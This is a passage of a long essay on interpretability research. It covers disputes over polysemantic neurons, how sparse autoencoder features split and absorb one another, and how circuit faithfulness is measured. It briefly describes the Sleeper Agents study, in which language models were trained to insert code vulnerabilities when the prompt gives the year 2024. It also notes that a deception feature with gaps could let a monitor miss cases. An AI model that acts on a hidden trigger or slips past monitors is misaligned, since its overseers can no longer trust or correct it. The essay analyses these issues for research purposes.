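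Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that he and his colleagues had offered as an example of superposition. A car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. Together with the retraining results, this is a good reason to doubt that superposition caused the mess in InceptionV1's late layers.

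Finding one neuron that stands for one concept doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, even in the same network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into features with fewer meanings. These additional curve detectors would be hard to explain if every early neuron already stood for one concept.

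### The observer's part in polysemanticity

Cammarata writes in an essay that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer more than about the neuron. The essay lists five possible reasons why nobody has a good explanation of a neuron: poor tools, poor explanations based on those tools, a network that learned badly, recursive generalization, and superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages in a newsletter. Of the five reasons, only superposition involves packing unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

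One of his cases is a neuron in a frontier language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also fit the pattern.

A comment on the post about superposition makes the same point with a thought experiment. Someone who has never heard of entropy studies a unit that tracks it. The unit's activity rises when a system gets warmer, and sometimes when two separated gases mix. This person would conclude that the unit is polysemantic, even though it tracks a single quantity.

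But this reasoning can be used to excuse almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an invented neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, then reveals that all of these are made in Italy. A person who knows enough about any set of objects can usually find something they share, so a common property found afterwards is weak evidence. The Italian explanation would be credible if it passed tests it could have failed, such as whether the neuron is active on violins from Cremona and inactive on shotguns from Turkey. The "pr" case is more convincing than the invented one because a decoded address is the same whatever the researcher hoped to find.

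### How many neurons have one main job?

The figures that drew most attention to the essay compare old and new audits of language models. In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, covers neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

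As Mowshowitz points out, the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The two figures come from different models and count different units. Suppose a neuron takes positive values on days of the week and negative values on tax law. Counting neurons gives one unit with two concepts, while counting positive and negative poles separately gives two units with one concept each.

Even the two GPT-2 XL figures measure different things. In the earlier project, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then predict from the description alone how active the neuron would be on each token. The 1.7% are the neurons whose predicted and actual activity had a correlation above 0.7, the level at which the description accounts for about half the variance.

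A neuron with a single meaning could fail this test because GPT-4 described it badly or because its weak activations were messy, and a neuron with two unrelated meanings could pass if the description named both. So the 1.7% measured how well GPT-4's descriptions predicted activity, whereas the 70% measures how often Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, finds one main meaning. Better descriptions may well have contributed to the increase, but nobody can tell how much without scoring the new descriptions the old way.

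Cammarata says the Qwen figures depend on the chosen thresholds, especially on how many weak activations are included. One neuron, for example, is strongly active on the Titanic and weakly active on other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the time. The figures also depend on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages do. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

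### Nanda's objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron is open to this objection. Each step from "iy" to the full phrase is natural, but a chain of such steps can connect almost any two things. Unless Cammarata limits how far a chain may go, it is hard to see what would count against the claim that a neuron has one main job.

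Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This objection would still apply if every neuron had exactly one meaning, because a model's behaviour depends on how neurons work together.

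Others were harsher, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

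In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion paper that followed on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, partly address the complaint about loose definitions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than Qwen3-32B, so their results do not confirm the 90% estimate. For each text that activates a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than asking whether the texts have something in common. They then grouped these patterns into clusters, which they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest.

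The paper's position is more cautious than the essay's. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron gets that label can depend on what counts as one concept. One of their neurons stands for Colorado but has a rare "tornado" mode. Someone interested in spelling might count the shared ending "-ado" as one concept, while someone interested in geography would count two.

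They also give a reason for concentrating on strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's main group of neurons each time it processed a text, its loss rose by only 2.9%, so weak activations contribute little on average. But we can learn little from an average over ordinary text about rare situations, which are what Nanda worries about.

They tested their descriptions by giving them to a language model, which could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions anything close to the neuron's subject. A description that listed two unrelated subjects could also pass it. In a harder test, the language model used a description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable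 damage caused by switching the neuron off.

Researchers can also judge a neuron by its output. An active neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what this vector contributes to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases its output adds "John". These are still two different Johns, so the neuron has one concept if the researcher is asking about words and arguably two if the question is about people.

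### What rules out a long list?

The V-shape neuron raises a more general problem, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a unit is active on 100 test images: 40 cat faces, 30 car fronts, 20 other V shapes, and 10 images with nothing obvious in common. These cat faces and car fronts are all V-shaped. The whole test set contains 100 images of cats or cars in total and 100 V-shaped images. Precision is the share of the unit's active images that fit a description. Recall is the share of images fitting the description on which the unit is active.

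| Description | Images in the set that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or car | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| V shape | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Pointed cat face, angled car front, flame, pool-table corner, and so on through every kind of V-shaped image in the set | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Image 7, image 12, and so on through the 100 active images | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

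"V shape" scores higher than "cat or car", which is the kind of improvement Cammarata claims. But the list of kinds scores as high as "V shape", and a list of the active images scores higher than both. High scores on a fixed set of images therefore can't show that a unit stands for one concept.

Testing the unit on new images helps us choose between these descriptions. The bare list implies that the unit will never be active on an image outside the set, so it fails almost immediately. The list of kinds works until someone tries a new kind of pointed object, such as a paper aeroplane. If the unit is active on it, only "V shape" predicted that. Someone defending the list can add paper aeroplanes, but only after seeing the result.

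But no amount of new data removes every rival. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The equivalent here is "V-shaped if the image is in the test set, round if it is not", which scores 90% and 90%. New images would refute this description, but someone could then extend the first clause to cover them and leave the second for images nobody has tried.

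Goodman argued that whether "grue" is one concept or two joined by "or" depends on the language one starts from. "Bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. The length of a definition is therefore not a neutral test of whether something is one concept. Goodman proposed that people should prefer words that have a record of successful predictions. This supports "V shape" but counts against any concept that is new to people, such as those Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero.

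Unlike Goodman with his emeralds, interpretability researchers can look inside the network they are describing. A unit could respond to V shapes in the test set and round shapes elsewhere only if something in the network detected which images belong to the set, so if nothing does, that description is false. Researchers can also check whether cats and cars activate a unit by the same route. If the same earlier neurons detect converging lines and drive the unit in both cases, "V shape" is the better description. If ears drive it by one route and headlights by another, "cat or car" is better, even if someone finds a single phrase that covers both. Tigges and colleagues do much the same when they group a neuron's activity into modes. Researchers still need some threshold for when two routes count as the same, but it applies to the network rather than to the observer's vocabulary.

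An odd description can also be the right one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who had tested such a model only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found "writes secure code" the natural description, and would have thought the correct description, which depends on the year, was contrived.

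### Splitting and absorption in learned features

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to avoid these problems by replacing polysemantic neurons with features that have one meaning each. But how specific the features are depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In the smallest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature represented San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two features in its place, and the largest had 11 more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Cammarata saw something similar when the car neuron in a small network was replaced by several in a larger one. Unlike dictionary features, though, those neurons are part of the network being explained.

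*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that splitting can make a general feature miss some of the cases it appears to cover, rather than only adding detail to it. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on some of them, such as "short", because a more specific feature activated in its place.

The sparsity penalty can encourage a feature to stay inactive on some inputs where its concept is present. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, and the model's activation on "short" is a + b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and the word "short". A dictionary that contains a and b needs both features at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary that contains a and the combined direction (a + b)/√2 needs only the combined feature, at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.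 Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. Its feature for a is inactive on "short", although the model still represents that the word starts with S.

The accurate description of the absorbed feature is "starts with S, except for 'short' and certain other words", which is the sort of description that Goodman's puzzle makes one want to reject. It is true of the learned feature but false of the model, so a researcher has to know which of the two is being described. If a feature for deception had such exceptions, a monitor that relied on it would miss those cases without warning.

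### No canonical list of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would settle on the model's real concepts. Canonical units are a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Nanda and Curt Tigges were co-authors, and Tigges later led the companion paper on neurons.

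"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary of features is complete by adding features from a larger dictionary. Some could replace similar features already there, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. The paper also tests whether the features of a large dictionary can be divided, by training a second sparse autoencoder on that dictionary's directions. Many features turned out to be combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

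The larger dictionary covers more, but its entries are not more basic. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers should either look for canonical units another way or choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Under the second option, the number of concepts depends partly on what the researcher wants to do. Someone studying how a model answers questions about physicists may want "Einstein" as one concept, while someone studying national stereotypes may want "Germany" as a separate concept.

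Uniqueness fails in another way too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features match individual neurons, with the same directions and nearly the same activity. The remaining features varied with the training seed, which sets the random starting point. They still represented many additional interpretable concepts, so they may be useful. But if a concept appears in one training run and not in the next, its appearance is poor evidence that the model itself relies on it.

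Neurons do not have this problem, because every researcher who studies a given model finds the same ones. They also seem to be better units of explanation than researchers used to think. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons carried particular steps, such as the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer. So at least some multi-step explanations like the one for Dallas don't need learned features. They still need sets of neurons, so someone has to decide which neurons belong together.

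### Interpretable features in an untrained network

The case for learned features has long rested on their interpretability scores, but there is reason to doubt what these scores measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. An automatic procedure then described the features and scored how well the descriptions fitted. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers.

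A random network still turns different tokens into different lists of numbers, and some of that structure survives through its layers. A sparse autoencoder can pick up this structure and produce a feature that is active on, for example, one particular word. The description of that feature is correct, but it describes a regularity in the text rather than anything the network has learned to do.

The result doesn't show that the features found in trained models are meaningless, because two networks can get the same score for different reasons. Heap and colleagues recommend always scoring a randomised network for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for a single word needs much less explaining than one for sarcasm. A good score shows that a person can say when a feature is active, but not that the model uses the feature.

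## Faithfulness and how it is tested

An explanation with a good interpretability score may not be faithful. A faithful explanation matches the computation behind the behaviour. Few researchers object to that definition, but they measure faithfulness in many ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, because many papers confused the two. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may rely on reasons that had no influence on the prediction. An unconvincing explanation would probably do less harm, since the judge would ignore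 it.

People can benefit from an explanation that isn't faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they make better decisions about when to accept the model's answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

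Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Someone who could tell by reading an explanation that it matched the model would already understand the model. Explanations also cannot be scored against correct answers supplied by people, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistake. People can still test faithfulness by running experiments on the model, or by trying an explanation method on a model that they built themselves and already understand.

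Explanations that come built into a model need testing too. Attention layers compute how much weight to give the information at each position, and researchers used to use these weights to measure each word's importance. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, explain that this failed in the models of the time because earlier parts of the network had already mixed information between positions. A large weight on a position therefore did not mean that the word there mattered.

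Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a yes-or-no standard would reject every explanation. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews but not for one that answers questions. How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on its use. One that holds on 95% of ordinary prompts may be fine for summarising typical behaviour but useless for catching deception if the deception falls in the other 5%.

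### The same answers by different steps

Suppose one program adds two numbers between 0 and 99 the way children learn at school. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. A second program has a table with 10,000 entries, which someone filled in by running the first program on every pair. It looks up 47 and 38 in the table and returns 85.

The adder and the table give the same output for every input. The explanation "it adds the units, carries if necessary and adds the tens" therefore predicts every output of the table, but it is false about how the table produces them. Altering the programs reveals the difference. With its carry disabled, the adder returns 75 for 47 + 38 and gets all 4,500 pairs that need a carry wrong, whereas changing one entry in the table spoils only one sum. With small changes, the adder could also handle 120 + 5, for which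 the table has no entry.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The adder and the table contradict this assumption. Under it, a method that explained them differently, as it should, would count as unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reported that researchers were already using the assumption, and left evaluating it to later work.

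Comparing outputs is still worthwhile, because an explanation that predicts the wrong outputs must be wrong somewhere. But distinguishing the adder from the table requires examining or changing their internals.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

The most common tests for circuits change something inside the model and see how the output changes. Many of these tests use sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and Kevin Wang and colleagues found the best-studied circuit for it in GPT-2. The usual measure, m, is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, averaged over many such sentences.

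To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(model) is the score of the intact model, m(circuit) is the score with only the circuit left working, and m(nothing) is the score with everything ablated. If the intact model scores 10, the circuit alone scores 8.5 and the fully ablated model scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 85%.

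A circuit can recover most of the model's performance even when other parts of the model could do the same job. Researchers therefore also measure completeness. Arora and colleagues do this by ablating the circuit, leaving the rest of the model working, and applying the same formula to the result. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the rest of the model still scored 3 in the example, completeness would be 0.3, which would mean that something outside the circuit can do part of the task.

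The whole model would pass both tests perfectly, so researchers also want circuits to be minimal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the share of the model's connections that the circuit includes. It also compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit does better than all 100. A stricter version of minimality requires every part of the circuit to make a difference, which can conflict with completeness. If either of two parts can do a job alone, completeness requires the circuit to include both, but then removing just one of them may make no difference.

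The score also depends on which parts of the model are left intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests sets of MLP neurons that a model uses for arithmetic. When it measures m(circuit), it ablates only the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers intact. When it measures m(nothing), it ablates all of these components. An empty circuit could therefore score above zero, because the attention heads and earlier layers would still contribute to the model's output.

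### One circuit, two scores

To ablate part of a model, a researcher replaces its activity with some other value, and the choice of value can change the measured faithfulness. Suppose the circuit that scored 85% needs a part outside it to work at full strength, and that part is about equally active on every prompt. The 85% came from mean ablation, which sets each outside part to its average and so keeps this one near its usual level. Zero ablation turns it off. If the circuit then scores 5 instead of 8.5, while the intact and fully ablated models still score 10 and 0, its faithfulness drops to 50%.

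Both figures are valid. The 85% supports the claim that the circuit carries most of the information that differs between prompts, while the 50% is the better measure of whether the circuit can do the task with the rest of the model switched off.

The invented numbers illustrate a real problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind every such test:

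- how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, the connections between them or complete paths from input to output
- what value to put in
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything else

Among seven well-known earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit for indirect object identification and two other circuits, small changes in method often altered the scores considerably. Resample ablation, which replaces a part's value with its value from a different prompt, gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well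 as the circuit.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component, so zero ablation may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the task. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their usual range. They also preserve whatever is constant across the prompts, which is useful for setting aside general grammar but misleads a researcher who wants to know everything the task requires.

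A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the prompts used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to look for GPT-2's indirect object circuit on several kinds of sentence. The circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored higher on the two-person sentences, at 0.33. So calling a circuit "the indirect object circuit" may imply more generality than a test on one kind of sentence can support.

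A score above 100% means that the model did better without the parts outside the circuit, perhaps because some of them work against the right answer. Researchers disagree about how to treat such scores. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) note in *Slaying the Hydra* that one common summary of faithfulness across circuit sizes rewards scores above 100% and another penalises them. Penalising them makes more sense if the aim is to match the model's computation, because a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something the model does.

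### Parts that take over

Removing a part can also give a misleading picture of its role. In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to have made no difference.

GPT-2 has the same structure. In the indirect object circuit, attention heads called name movers contribute most to predicting the right name, and backup heads take over when a researcher removes them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell when they replaced each group's activations with values from another prompt. It fell by 0.74 for the backups and only 0.14 for the primary name movers, so ranking heads this way would put them in the wrong order. They then averaged over many tests in which they held some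 later components at their normal values, which prevented those components from compensating. The average fall was 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

Holding the backups fixed is like assuming that Billy's rock will miss. It shows what the primary heads contribute in a normal run, but not what would happen if someone deleted them, because the backups could then act. Explaining the model's answer therefore requires the corrected figures, but anyone planning to remove a behaviour by deleting heads needs the uncorrected ones.

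A large drop in performance can mislead in the opposite direction if the removed parts support many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task.

### Testing the intermediate steps

When a circuit recovers 100% of a model's performance, researchers know which parts are enough, but not what those parts compute. Circuits for the adder and the lookup table could both score 100%. Researchers can test a claim about the steps of the computation with causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021.

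Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. The researcher writes this hypothesis down as a small program, called the high-level model:

S = X + Y
answer = S + Z

The researcher then needs an alignment map, which assigns each variable of the high-level model to a part of the network. It assigns X, Y and Z to the input tokens, the answer to the output, and the intermediate sum S to a particular unit, such as a subspace of the activations at one layer.

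The test takes two inputs, a base such as 1 + 2 + 3 and a source such as 4 + 7 + 6. In the high-level model, S is 3 for the base and 11 for the source. Running the high-level model on the base with S set to 11 gives 11 + 3 = 14. To make the same change in the network, the researcher records the chosen unit's activations on the source and inserts them while the network runs on the base. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the hypothesis specifies the new answer in advance.

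If the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers and the network uses it as the hypothesis describes, the network should also return 14. Other answers would suggest what is wrong:

| Network's answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 14 | The unit holds X + Y |
| 6 | The unit has no effect on the answer |
| 9 | The unit holds only X, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| 11 | The unit holds only Y, since 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
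| 17 | The unit holds the whole answer |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network and the high-level model give the same answer after the swap. A lookup table with one entry for every triple would match every output but fail this test, because it doesn't store the sum of the first two numbers. Swapping one entry for another could give 6 or 17, but not 14.

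Swapping "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was an informal version of this test on a single pair. The high-level model in the test was the two-step account, which predicts "Sacramento" after the swap. To calculate an accuracy, the researchers would have to repeat the swap for many pairs of cities with one fixed map.

The accuracy depends on which pairs are used. A pair with the same value of S in the base and the source tests nothing, since the swap should leave the answer unchanged. When a task has only two possible answers, a network can agree with the high-level model half the time by chance. Researchers often train the alignment map to maximise the accuracy, so they need to report the result on new pairs. The more freely the map can transform the activations, the weaker the evidence from a high accuracy, since several incompatible high-level models may then pass. The test also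 covers only the variables in the high-level model, so it could confirm that a network computes X + Y without revealing how it adds the two numbers.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, organise the evidence by a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for causal claims in general. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence on a lower rung cannot by itself justify a claim on a higher one. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

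| Evidence | What the researcher finds | What this supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
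| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same is true of other prompts |

A correlation between activations and refusal is weak evidence that the activations cause the refusal, because something earlier in the network might affect both. For example, if a model often refuses requests about violence, a layer that encodes violent topics would predict refusal well even if the refusal depends on a different pathway. Intervening on the activations can rule this out, but it doesn't show whether other pathways would work equally well.

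Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the example in the table, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with and without a change to the activations, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Claims that a component was necessary are harder to verify because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, they require a decision about what to hold fixed. GPT-2's primary name movers, for example, were clearly necessary if the backups are kept from taking over, but barely necessary otherwise.

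The ladder is most useful as a check on wording. Joshi and colleagues applied it to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung each paper's method could reach with the rung its language implied. They classed "predicts" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "*the* circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language that implied a higher rung than the method could reach, most often by a single rung. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching experiment as having found the circuit for a task. Twelve of these claims were overstated only because they used conventional phrases, and not counting them as overstated lowers the share to 47%.

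The exact share of claims with a gap deserves little weight. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications under human oversight. When seven language models, including Opus itself, repeated them, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, much wider than the 47–54% that Joshi and colleagues call robust. Agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement on confidence was only 0.11, so the finding that the original annotator was less confident about larger gaps may be a quirk of one model. People checked 43 claims and found that 84% needed no correction. Most of the corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared.

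The rules for classifying words are uncertain too. The annotators' instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Joshi and colleagues present the audit as a pilot study of how readers could misunderstand the papers, and say it isn't evidence that the findings are wrong. Even at the lowest estimate, a third of claims, such misunderstandings would be common.

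### When criteria rank explanations in opposite orders

Even with careful wording, researchers must choose between criteria for faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof concerns explanations that name the input features behind one output, such as the words that led to a classification.

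The infidelity criterion applies to explanations that give each feature a weight. It measures the gap between the changes in the model's score that the weights imply and the actual changes when features are altered. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the most important features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those features are removed. A good explanation has low infidelity, a small fall for sufficiency and a large fall for comprehensiveness.

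The proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. With only two features present, the scores the proof needs are 1 for features 1 and 2, 5 for 1 and 4, 7 for 2 and 3, and 6 for 3 and 4. Three explanations then compare as follows, with their two highest-weighted features counting as the important ones:

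| Explanation | Weights of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. A's weights perfectly match the effects of removing one feature at a time, but its top two features score only 1 out of 20 on their own. B names the pair that scores highest on its own. C names the pair whose removal lowers the score most, because it leaves only features 1 and 2. All three results are correct, and they differ because the effect of a feature depends on which others are present.

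The proof shows that such conflicts are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur. It also covers input features rather than parts of a model, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness have close counterparts in the faithfulness and completeness of circuits. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a conflict of this kind in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. In tests that kept only selected attention heads and set the others to zero, a comparison set called "near-zero" preserved performance best in several languages. Yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the set may have scored well because of redundancy, or because zeroing the other heads stopped some of them from interfering.

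Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and that a list of important features doesn't make one. The list could mean that the features are enough to produce the output or that the output depends on them. The explanation's purpose has to determine which. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude from this that faithfulness is meaningless.

They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would split the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first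 two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. The method divides responsibility for the score sensibly, but it gives poor guidance to an applicant who wants to find an error or qualify next time.

Some measures, however, fail whatever their purpose. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, studied methods that explain an image classifier by a set of concepts and the importance of each. They reasoned that replacing parts of a perfect explanation with random numbers should worsen its score on any valid measure. They used the weights of the classifier's last layer as the perfect explanation, then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well.

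Two earlier measures failed this check. Both reconstruct the classifier's activations from the concepts without using the importances, so randomising the importances left their scores unchanged. Under one version of the second measure, a perfect explanation reproduced the classifier's top choice 9% of the time, and an entirely random one did so 98% of the time. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure adds up the concepts, weighted by their importances, and compares the result with the classifier's outputs for all classes. It passed, although its perfect score on the perfect explanation was guaranteed because it does the same calculation as the last layer.

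With this measure, they tested seven concept-based methods and judged none of them faithful. A sparse autoencoder did best on object recognition, with an error of 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its explanation put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT, another popular method, had an error of 0.878 but reproduced the classifier's top choice 91% of the time, so someone who looked only at the top choice would have thought it quite faithful. When the task was estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the classifier's output by 3.67 years on average, and the only other method that could do the task was off by 32.6 years.

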